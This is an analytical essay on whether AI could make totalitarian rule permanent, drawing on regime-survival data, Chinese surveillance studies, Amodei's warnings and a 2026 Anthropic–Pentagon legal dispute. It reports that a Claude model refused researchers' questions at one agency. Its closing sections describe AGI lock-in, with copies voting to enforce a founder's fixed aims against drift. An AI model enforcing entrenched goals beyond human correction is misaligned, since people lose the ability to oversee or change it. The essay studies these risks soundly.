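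Whether inspectors can watch only data centres depends on how long a pause lasts. A training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $1,000 after twenty halvings. If hardware prices halved every two and a half years and nothing else changed, that would take fifty years. If algorithms also kept improving at Barnett's rate, it would take eleven to twelve years. That is probably too short, because a pause would slow research, and the estimate for algorithms is very uncertain. Even so, a ten-year pause could work by watching large sites, while a pause of a century would probably have to police research and home computers as well.

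Supporters can answer that a pause needs to last only until researchers learn to make AI safe. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary success at restraint could make a significant difference. Barnett doubts that governments would end a pause, because nobody can prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions, and because an industry that has been held back might leap ahead when the pause ends. He points to Germany, where a three-month halt to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. A treaty could guard against this by expiring on a fixed date unless every member votes to renew it. But then any country that wanted to race could end the pause by voting no.

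The same trade-off applies to letting countries leave the treaty. If any country can expel the inspectors, the treaty protects less well against AI but preserves the independent countries that Caplan thinks prevent permanent tyranny. By his estimates, the risk of such tyranny under an agreement that does not reduce the number of countries is closer to 0.1% than to 25%.

Caplan would probably reply that his global environmental agency also begins as a treaty between independent countries, and that it gains power because environmental rules affect the whole economy. Today an agency that inspected only the largest training runs would have a fairly narrow job. But if AI came to do most of the world's work, an agency that could decide who may use advanced chips would control most of the economy, even if it had never put a camera in anyone's home.

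## Why past totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan fears world government because he thinks free neighbours are a large part of the reason totalitarian regimes have not lasted. In extracts from his chapter that Econlib (2005) published, he asks whether their short lives were "inherent or accidental". If totalitarian rule collapses by its nature, there is little reason to worry about a permanent version, but if the twentieth-century regimes fell through bad luck and avoidable mistakes, a later ruler could learn from them.

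80,000 Hours attributes the collapse of past totalitarian regimes to competition from other countries, resistance at home, and the succession problem (the risk that a regime's next leaders will not keep to its founder's aims). Several collapses involved more than one of these, so it is often hard to tell which mattered most.

### War and foreign competition

Nazi Germany is the clearest case of a totalitarian regime defeated from outside. Hitler had said his Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted a little over twelve, from his appointment as chancellor in January 1933 to Germany's surrender in May 1945. In 1941 he invaded the Soviet Union while Britain was still fighting him, and that December he declared war on the United States, whose economy alone was much larger than Germany's. Nobody inside Germany managed to stop him. Army officers tried to kill him with a bomb in July 1944,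 but he survived, had the plotters executed, and fought on until Soviet troops were in Berlin.

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years. They took Phnom Penh in April 1975, and while killing their own people they also raided villages in Vietnam, a far stronger country. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and captured Phnom Penh in two weeks. Foreign armies also defeated Fascist Italy and imperial Japan.

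Both Hitler and the Khmer Rouge started the fighting that destroyed them, and their ideologies gave them reasons to. Hitler wanted land in the east, and the Khmer Rouge wanted territory that Cambodia had lost to Vietnam centuries earlier. A movement that promises its followers conquest will find it hard to stay at peace, so war may be partly inherent in this kind of rule. But a more cautious ruler could attack only weak countries, or none. It is also far more dangerous to invade a state that has nuclear weapons.

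Foreign intervention has removed few dictators since 1945. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik examined every authoritarian leader who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, which excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. He could establish how 303 of them lost power, and foreign intervention removed only 16.

### Resistance at home

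The fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in Romania fits the popular picture of how a dictatorship ends. After nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in Timișoara in December 1989, and Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn them. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days he was under arrest, and after a summary trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

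Of the 303 dictators in Svolik's data, 205, or more than two-thirds, lost power to insiders from their own circle, government or security forces. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, which together make about a fifth. Assassins killed 20.

The death or removal of a leader often leaves the regime in place. Islamic extremists killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, hoping to end secular rule, and another military officer took over. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, therefore track regimes as well as leaders. Their data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and about half of the regime changes led to another autocracy. Geddes had earlier found that one-party regimes tend to last longest and military ones shortest. This is discouraging, because most totalitarian regimes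 have been one-party regimes.

The Soviet Union shows how long such a party can last and how quickly it can fall. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors soon cut back the killing, and in 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a party congress. Leonid Brezhnev and other colleagues removed Khrushchev in 1964, but the party kept ruling, with far less violence than under Stalin. Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* that regimes like Stalin's needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and that most of it was meant to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of the state.

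Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, gave up much of the party's remaining control. He loosened censorship, allowed competitive elections, and in 1989 let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops. Independence movements grew in the Soviet republics. In August 1991 hard-liners from the party, army and secret police detained him and sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds gathered to defend the Russian parliament, the troops did not storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days. The Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year, 74 years after the revolution.

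Caplan (2010) thinks the Soviet regime fell because its last leaders "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He argues that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people, starting with active dissidents and eventually including anyone who had ever visited the West, and would still be in power. One reader correctly replied that murder would not have made the country any richer, but another pointed out that a regime can keep power without saving its economy, as North Korea has.

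Events in China support Caplan. In June 1989 the Chinese leadership sent the army against demonstrators in Beijing, the soldiers fired, and the party is still in power. The New York Review of Books suggests that the difference between China and the Soviet Union was partly generational. China's aged leaders feared that an independent workers' movement would follow the students. Gorbachev belonged to the fourth or fifth generation of Soviet leaders, and by the time he took over, his country had lost a sixty-year economic competition with the West. Crowds could bring the Soviet regime down only because its leaders had become unwilling to kill enough of them, or could no longer rely on soldiers to do it, so the collapse was not simply a victory for resistance. A regime with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire.

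Almost nobody predicted the Soviet collapse. According to *Everything You Think You Know About the Collapse of the Soviet Union Is Wrong* (2011), one reason may be that some Western experts had come to exaggerate the regime's stability and legitimacy. But Cold War strategists were just as surprised. George Kennan, an architect of American policy towards the Soviet Union, found it hard to think of any event in modern international history "more strange and startling".

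The economist Timur Kuran explains revolutions in general by arguing that people who fear punishment hide what they think, which he calls preference falsification, so nobody knows how many others also hate the regime. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, combines this with the idea that people have different thresholds for action. Some will protest alone, while others will join only a large crowd.

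Suppose that ten people live under a dictator and all of them want him gone. One will protest whatever the others do, the next will join once one person is protesting, the next once two are, and so on up to the last, who needs to see nine. All ten end up protesting. Now suppose that the second person needs to see two protesters instead of one. The first person protests alone, nobody joins, and the dictator stays in power. The two countries differ only in how many protesters one person needs to see before joining, which neither a foreign expert nor the dictator could easily find out.

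If Kuran is right, a regime that looks solid may collapse after one small protest, and one that everyone secretly hates may last for decades. This gives rulers a strong motive to find out what people privately think.

### Succession and the loss of faith

In China, totalitarian rule ended without the Communist Party losing power. Mao Zedong died in September 1976. Within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies, who wanted to continue the Cultural Revolution. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, returned to office in 1977 and was effectively in charge by the end of 1978. He let people return to relatively normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy. If Mao's widow had arrested Hua first, totalitarian rule might have continued.

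Caplan holds that "succession is the key to longevity" for totalitarian regimes. He also believes that ruthlessness keeps a regime in power, so a reader asked him in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* why later leaders so often lost their nerve. Caplan attributes this to a loss of faith, which came partly from seeing richer and freer countries.

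Deng's career fits this well. He visited Japan and Singapore in late 1978, shortly before the party adopted his reforms, and saw how far ahead they were. But time spent in richer, freer countries does not reliably make rulers milder. Pol Pot became a communist while studying in Paris. Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor in London when his brother's death made him heir to the Syrian presidency, and he later waged a brutal war against his own people. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland. Caplan claims only a tendency, and there are too few cases to say how strong it is.

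Svolik's theory suggests a different reason why terror eases after a founder dies. He distinguishes "contested" autocrats, whose allies can still threaten to remove them, from "established" ones, who have gathered so much power that the threat is no longer credible. Few dictators become established, but Stalin did. Established autocrats usually lose power in ways that have little to do with their allies. A stroke killed Stalin, a foreign occupation brought down Saddam Hussein, and a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi.

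When an established autocrat dies, nobody inherits all his power at once. His senior colleagues have spent years afraid that he would have them killed, so each has reason to stop any of the others from becoming like him. They can do this without any change in their beliefs. Khrushchev's colleagues pensioned him off when they removed him, whereas Stalin had his defeated rivals shot. On this account, succession softens a regime mainly by dividing power for a while, and the regime could harden again once one person has consolidated power.

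In a Kellogg Institute interview, the political scientist Minxin Pei argued that China is now closer to totalitarianism than to ordinary authoritarian rule, after a period in the 1980s when real political reform seemed possible. His interviewer left open whether this goes too far. If Pei is right, Mao's death only interrupted totalitarian rule in China.

Even if succession is the main weakness, a ruler who never aged might not solve it. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used databases of political leaders to estimate how the chance of losing power changes with age, then modelled a world in which authoritarian leaders did not grow old. He said in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, that these leaders ruled for an average of four years longer than the normal twelve or so.

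The effect is small because few dictators die of natural causes. A dictator's risk of losing power is high at first, when he has many enemies, falls as he gets rid of them, and then slowly rises, partly because of age. Most who lose power are removed by people around them, which agrees with Svolik's count. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that dictators' average age has nevertheless risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55 because democratic institutions replace them regularly.

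Caplan has estimated an 80% chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia. He and Sandberg may both be right, because Sandberg's figure is an average over all kinds of dictators, most of whom never became as secure as Stalin. Age was the main threat to rulers like Stalin, Mao and the first two Kims, who all died in office of natural causes.

Caplan's 80% chance of survival still implies a yearly risk of about 0.34%, because Stalin had been dead for 65 years when the interview appeared. At that rate, an ageless Stalin would have about a 3% chance of lasting a thousand years.

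### North Korea

North Korea is evidence against the view that totalitarian regimes always fall. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948, longer than the communists ruled Russia, and the regime has survived all three dangers.

In 1950 Kim Il-Sung invaded South Korea, starting a war that nearly destroyed North Korea before Chinese troops rescued it. In the 1990s, after Soviet support had ended, a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people and perhaps far more, yet no uprising followed. The Kim family has also managed two successions, in 1994 and 2011. Kim Jong Un, the founder's grandson, dealt with the threat from insiders by ordering the execution of his uncle, one of the most powerful men in the country.

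Hereditary succession probably helps totalitarian regimes last. Khrushchev could denounce Stalin and keep his job, but a Kim who denounced his father or grandfather would be attacking his own claim to rule. Heredity is not enough, though. Rebels overthrew the Assads in 2024, after the family had ruled Syria for 54 years and two generations.

Caplan's argument that isolation makes a regime easy to remove also works less well for North Korea. The country has fallen very far behind South Korea, but removing its regime would be extremely risky because it has nuclear weapons and borders China, which doesn't want it to collapse. A poor regime with nuclear weapons and a powerful ally may be able to survive without keeping up.

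None of this shows that the regime is permanent. It controls about 26 million people and depends heavily on one neighbour. If Kuran is right, its outward calm is also little evidence of what its people would do if they thought others would join them.

### How long a regime could last

In a simple model, a regime has the same chance h of falling every year, however old it is. Its chance of surviving n years is then (1 − h)^n. If h is 2.5%, the regime has an even chance of reaching its 28th year, but its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.975^1000, or about 1 in 100 billion. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, h would have to be about 0.07%, some 36 times lower. For a 99% chance, it would have to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

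A yearly risk of 2.5% is a reasonable summary of the cases above.

| Regime | Years of totalitarian rule | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 74, or 24 if only Stalin's rule from 1929 counts | Collapse in 1991, or softening after Stalin's death |
| Nazi Germany | 12 | Military defeat |
| North Korea | 78 so far | It has not ended |
| China under Mao | 27 | Reform by his successors |
| Khmer Rouge | Almost 4 | Invasion by Vietnam |

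Together these regimes lasted about 195 years, and four of the five ended, a rate of about 2% a year. If only Stalin's years are counted for the Soviet Union, the total is 145 years and the rate is nearly 3%.

There is some evidence that autocratic rule faces a constant risk of ending. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg studied the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. They found that reigns ended at a constant rate, however long the emperor had already ruled, and that half were over within ten years. Sandberg's modern dictators, by contrast, face less risk after the dangerous early period. Although Chinese dynasties rose and fell, the country kept returning to rule by an emperor for more than 2,100 years. That system was not totalitarian, since no emperor could control the daily life of every village, but it shows that a system of rule can survive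 the fall of a ruler, or even of a dynasty.

On the constant-risk model, North Korea's survival is not very surprising. A regime with a 2.5% yearly risk of ending has about a 14% chance of lasting 78 years. Four of the regimes in the table began by 1949, and the chance that at least one of four such regimes would last that long is about 45%. So North Korea might be an ordinary totalitarian regime that has been lucky.

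North Korea might also be an unusually durable kind of regime. Suppose that nine out of ten totalitarian regimes have a 2.5% chance of ending each year, and that the tenth has reduced its chance to 0.07%. A durable regime then has an even chance of lasting a thousand years, so a new regime, which has a one-in-ten chance of being durable, has about a 5% chance. Because durable regimes are much more likely to survive their first 78 years, the chance that North Korea is one of them is about 43%, and its chance of lasting another thousand years is about one in five. The chance of permanent totalitarianism therefore depends far more on a few unusual regimes than on the average one. Other political systems show the same pattern. The blog Abandoned Footnotes found that most "patterns of authority" do not last long but that a few have lasted for more than a century, among them Afghanistan's hereditary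 monarchy, from 1800 to 1935.

A regime might also become less likely to end as it ages, because it has eliminated its enemies or acquired better tools of control. If its yearly risk of ending were 2.5% for the first fifty years and 0.07% after that, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 15%.

Four endings among five regimes are very strong evidence that the typical annual risk of ending was higher than 0.07%, since at that rate the chance of four or more endings in a combined 195 years would be around 1 in 80,000. The true average could still be well below 2%. The 95% confidence interval extends down to about 0.6%, which would raise the chance of lasting a thousand years from 1 in 100 billion to about 1 in 400. The sample is also too small to rule out a rare, more durable kind of regime. If one regime in ten were of that kind, there would be a 59% chance that none of these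 five was.

The sample also depends on which regimes count as totalitarian. Including Fascist Italy adds a 21-year regime that ended when Mussolini's colleagues voted against him, two weeks after the Allies landed in Sicily. If Pei is right about China, it may count as a regime that has partly recovered.

The larger difficulty is that in all of the 195 years, these regimes shared the world with free or at least rival countries, which sometimes invaded them, armed their enemies, took in their refugees and showed their future leaders another way to live. The regimes also relied on human soldiers and police to enforce their orders, and on human heirs.

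## What AI surveillance and enforcement do now

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people carrying out their orders will tolerate, and that most people have some limit. He warns that AI could remove this constraint. Surveillance also takes a lot of labour. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and well over 150,000 informers. A ruler who used machines for surveillance and armed force would need far fewer loyal people.

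Amodei's worst fears concern "powerful AI", which doesn't exist yet. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He thinks it could be one or two years away, or considerably further. He describes four tools it would give a dictator, each of which would weaken at least one of the causes that have ended totalitarian regimes.

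| Tool | What Amodei fears | What it would protect a regime from |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Millions or billions of armed drones that can defeat any army and follow every citizen | Foreign armies, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd |
| Surveillance | AI that reads all communications and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said so | Protest movements and plots by insiders |
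| Propaganda | A personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and shapes all their opinions | Popular anger, and future leaders' loss of faith |
| Strategic advice | A "virtual Bismarck" that plans diplomacy, war and research | Foreign competition, and the ruler's own mistakes |

He also ranks the actors who might misuse these tools. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second. Their laws and customs normally stop them from turning the army and the intelligence services on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round these safeguards. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres come third, because their governments could seize the centres. AI companies come fourth, because they have the models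 and millions of users but lack the legal powers of a state.

A critic in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* finds it strange that Amodei cites Chinese repression to justify helping America build weapons, since he concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of that repression. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that other critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, though he includes his own industry in the ranking.

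### Surveillance in China

Most of the evidence concerns surveillance, and most of it comes from China. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) considers a dictator who doesn't know who hates him. He can prevent an uprising by arresting the few radicals who would organise it, or by spending enough on welfare and public services that moderately unhappy people don't join. Arrests are cheaper if the police can find the right people, so Xu predicts that better surveillance will bring more arrests and less welfare.

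Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system. Its first phase, which ended in 2005, linked population databases to internet monitoring and to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Some places finished the system earlier than others, so Xu could compare how spending changed in counties with and without it, using data on about 2,860 counties from 1994 to 2007. Counties with a finished system raised their spending on public security 3.6% to 11.6% more than the others, depending on the statistical method.

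A later phase put surveillance cameras in 660 pilot counties. The number of recorded political prisoners nearly doubled there relative to other counties, and the result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with better surveillance. This is some evidence against the hope, raised by 80,000 Hours, that a more secure ruler would treat people better, although China's rulers are far from certain of keeping power.

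The increase was small in absolute terms, about 0.1 prisoners per county per year, or roughly 66 a year if it applied to all 660 counties, though the records surely miss many political prisoners. By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. The police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or the dissidents may have learned to hide, but Xu could not tell which. He was also studying databases and cameras, many of which predated good facial recognition.

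For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and searched about three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI. Local police bought more of it in the three months after unrest. This makes the technology's effect hard to measure, because the places with the most AI also have the most unrest.

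To get round this, the researchers used the weather, which can make protest more likely for reasons unrelated to police technology. Where the existing stock of police AI was one standard deviation higher, weather that favours protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, it had about half as much effect. Cameras without AI made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks.

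This is the best evidence that AI helps an autocracy suppress unrest, but the estimate for AI alone is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The estimate also concerns local incidents, few of which threatened the government. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Their work also bears on Amodei's argument about human enforcers. A year after buying facial recognition AI, police departments were hiring significantly fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. This suggests that the software was replacing officers on patrol, but that departments still needed people to interpret its output.

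Repression can still take a lot of labour, as it does in Xinjiang. Since 2017 the Chinese government has detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and members of other Muslim peoples there. The police pool data from checkpoints, cameras and phones, and software picks out people for officers to investigate. But the government also recruited tens of thousands of extra police, sent officials to stay in people's homes, and staffed the camps with human guards. Steven Feldstein, in a book extract published in Princeton Alumni Weekly, describes Xinjiang as part of a wider pattern in which autocrats use digital technology to make their existing repression more effective.

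### False alarms and frightened citizens

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that AI can pick out future rebels from a whole population. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system classifies 99% of people correctly, it will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police can raise the threshold for suspicion, but then they will miss more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the calibration dilemma and think that no improvement in AI will remove it.

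That seems too strong. A system that classified 99.99% of people correctly would flag about 100 innocent people in a million, and a police force could investigate all of them. A totalitarian regime might also tolerate 10,000 per million. Stalin's police arrested about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938, close to 1% of the Soviet population, and most of them had done nothing. False alarms still harm the regime somewhat, because people learn that obedience won't keep them safe. But they constrain a regime that rules by terror much less than a government that cares about its reputation.

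Data quality is a harder problem. People who know the police are watching use coded language, leave their phones at home or talk in private. Local officials report whatever makes them look competent, and may hide unrest or exaggerate threats to do so. Companies that sell surveillance systems overstate their accuracy. A model trained on these records mostly learns how frightened people behave when they think someone is watching. Because its results look objective, the ruler may trust them and end up worse informed than before.

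In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly abused the "health code", a phone-based system that used colours to show who might carry COVID-19. They turned codes red to stop customers of several rural banks from travelling to protest after a corruption scandal. Anyone in Beijing who trusted the data would have concluded that these customers were a health risk.

Xu thinks digital surveillance solves the dictator's information problem, while Anastasopoulos and Lian think the problem persists. Both may be partly right, because they are describing different tasks. Much of the Golden Shield system's work was following people the police had already listed as troublemakers, and Anastasopoulos and Lian agree that AI is good at this. They doubt that it can find opponents the police haven't listed. In Kuran's account of revolutions, those people matter most, because they hide their views until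 they see others protesting.

Surveillance has failed to prevent several large protests. In November 2022, after nearly three years of strict pandemic controls, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated with blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. Within weeks the government lifted most of the controls, though it also detained or pressured some protesters. Iran's government used AI-equipped street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions of Iranians joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

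These cases are consistent with the Chinese statistics. If AI cuts the effect of protest-prone weather by a quarter or a half, plenty of protests will still happen, and the biggest may be the hardest to stop because so many people share the same grievance. The protests show that surveillance can't be relied on to prevent mass unrest. But both governments are still in power, so the protests provide little evidence about whether mass unrest can bring down a regime that has such surveillance.

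Theorists disagree about whether such technology favours the state or its citizens. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu 2023) uses game theory to model a technology that helps citizens organise but also helps the state repress them before they do. It concludes that the technology may well strengthen the state. *State surveillance and collective dissent* (Nandong) models a government that uses surveillance to decide whether to repress. Citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which frightens them. But if they also have access to public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and give them stronger reasons to protest. The effect of surveillance may therefore depend on whether the regime also controls what people can learn.

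### Propaganda, weapons and advice

Amodei bases his warning about AI propaganda on two current phenomena, "AI psychosis" and people's attachment to AI "girlfriends". He infers that a much stronger system that had learned about people over years of interaction could essentially brainwash many of them, perhaps most, into any ideology. This is conjecture. The people most affected by today's chatbots usually chose to spend a lot of time with them, and may be unusually vulnerable. People might also trust an AI companion less if they knew their government supplied it.

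Ordinary propaganda and censorship already help hide repression. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports an experiment with 750 Chinese college students on the social credit system, a set of schemes for rating how trustworthy people are. Students supported the system less when the researchers told them that the state could use it for repression. Their support had depended partly on not knowing this, and censorship could keep them ignorant without any AI.

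*The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports another experiment, with over 500 students, in which digital and in-person surveillance both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to people's trust in one another and in the government. A camera doesn't give people reason to distrust their friends, as the Stasi's informers did in East Germany. If this result holds outside universities, AI could give a regime much of the Stasi's control with less resentment.

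Language models help censors but also pose a risk to them, because a chatbot might tell a user something forbidden. China's rules for generative AI require companies to verify users' identities, control content and have people review politically sensitive functions. The last requirement suggests that regulators do not yet trust software to censor on its own.

Autonomous weapons would do the most to free a ruler from human enforcers. Amodei notes that the drones in Ukraine are not yet fully autonomous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. No government has yet kept power with such an army. Iran's use of foreign militias in January is an older way to deal with soldiers refusing orders, since foreigners may be more willing to shoot at a crowd than soldiers from the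 same towns.

Drones might also protect a regime from foreign armies, though nuclear weapons would still deter an attack on a country that has them. Amodei is not sure this deterrence would last, because he thinks powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, disable the satellites that detect launches, or influence the people who operate the weapons. He argues that a country could use AI to defend itself against drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, but only if its AI were about as strong as the attacker's. Even then, like Caplan, he fears a world divided among a few autocracies.

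Nobody has measured how much AI advice would help a dictator. A good strategist might have told Hitler not to declare war on the United States. But an AI adviser would depend on the same reports that mislead the ruler, and he could ignore its advice, as Stalin ignored warnings of a German invasion in 1941. If officials trained it to please him, it might just agree with him.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

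Democracies face a version of the same problem, and in 2026 it led to a legal fight over who can refuse to take part. At the start of the year, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations broke down and, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026), the contract collapsed.

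On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed his department to ban its products from military contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation under one law was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

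On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority, unlike the dissenting judge, did not think this law required bad intent by the company. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

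The majority also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence the model, since the company had trained it and could in theory send it updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the ruling. The department has meanwhile stopped using Anthropic's products.

Both cases were about whether the government could exclude a supplier, so they did not settle whether it may use AI for mass surveillance or let weapons choose their own targets. A demand for all lawful uses does not show that the department planned to do either. The department also had a reasonable argument about democracy, because a private company that can veto lawful military operations has power nobody elected it to hold.

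But "lawful" uses may include a lot of surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches, yet Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation held in public. This used to matter little because nobody could listen to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out what most citizens think of the government. Amodei would ban domestic mass surveillance, and he wants the law to put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts, legislatures and senior human commanders.

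The dispute also bears on his argument about enforcers. Each soldier can refuse an order, and a government can't easily replace a whole army. When AI does the work, only a handful of developers can refuse, either directly or through the limits they train into their models, and a government that dislikes those limits can look for another supplier. Anthropic's objection stopped the department from using Claude for the two purposes, but not from pursuing them with another company's model. This weakness matters much more in a dictatorship, where an AI company that refused the ruler would have no independent court to turn to.

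### Which causes of collapse AI has weakened

Of the threats to a regime, AI has measurably weakened only resistance at home, and the effect looks modest. Even a large effect on protest would leave most of the danger to a regime in place, because popular uprisings and public pressure removed only about a fifth of the dictators in Svolik's data. If AI halved that part of the risk and changed nothing else, a regime's yearly risk of falling would drop from 2.5% to 2.25%. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would rise from about 1 in 100 billion to about 1 in 8 billion, which is still practically zero. These figures are crude because Svolik counted leaders, not regimes.

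Surveillance might also help a ruler catch plotters among his own generals and ministers, who have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. But the Chinese research measured protests and arrests of activists, not coups. Dictatorships that rely heavily on digital repression tend to last longer, although this may be because secure governments can better afford it.

There is no direct evidence that AI has made any autocracy safer from foreign competition. The closest evidence comes from Beraja and colleagues, who studied companies that sold facial recognition to Chinese police after unrest. Two years after their first such contract, these companies had produced about 49% more software than they otherwise would have, including more for commercial customers, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Caplan expects a regime that closes itself off to fall behind its rivals,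 but in this industry repression seems to have helped China keep up. However, facial recognition is a small part of an economy, and China still trades with and learns from the rest of the world.

No one has measured how AI surveillance affects succession in dictatorships. Dictators still age, and the colleagues who will choose their successors have spent their lives learning to hide what they think.

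## Whether AI could make a regime permanent

Every regime so far has depended on people who age, change their minds and sometimes refuse orders. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could end this dependence. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so it need not be superintelligent. They think an institution that relied on such AI could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The same methods could protect human rights in a democracy or keep a dictator's subjects obedient.

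### Storing a founder's aims

A dead founder can't object when his heirs reinterpret him. Writing preserves some of his views, but nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a moral dilemma that a new technology creates. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could store its aims in a mind that could be consulted. An AI could learn how the founder would decide difficult cases by discussing them with him at length. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer (whole-brain emulation), the regime could preserve the founder's own mind.

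William MacAskill restates the idea in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A power that dominated the world could train an AGI to understand a constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, then put it in charge of the army and the police robots. The regime would keep copies in many places and reload the original to check that the AGIs at work still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to tell the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means.

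Keeping the data intact is the easy part. Suppose each stored bit (a 0 or a 1) has a chance of about 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping by accident on any given day. In a petabyte (a million gigabytes), about 120,000 bits would flip every day. If the computer stores five copies of each bit and resets all five to the majority value every day, the chance of losing even one bit of the original in a billion years is about 1 in 10,000. With three copies, about two million bits would be lost over the same period.

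Storing copies far apart protects them against fires and earthquakes. If five archives on different continents each had a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day and took a day to rebuild, the chance that all five would ever be down on the same day in a billion years would be about 0.04%. The whole system takes 25 times as much storage as a single copy, which is cheap for a few crucial minds, but somebody has to keep supplying electricity and new hardware.

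A regime could protect its decisions in the same way. It could keep several copies of the AI that interprets the founder's aims, have each copy judge separately, and follow the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least two of three copies go wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, the chance of a wrong majority is about 1 in 100,000.

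| Copies voting | Chance that one vote goes wrong | Wrong votes in a million | Wrong votes in a million if all copies also fail together once in 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | About 11,000 |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | About 300 | About 1,300 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | About 1,010 |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | About 0.0004 | About 1,000 |

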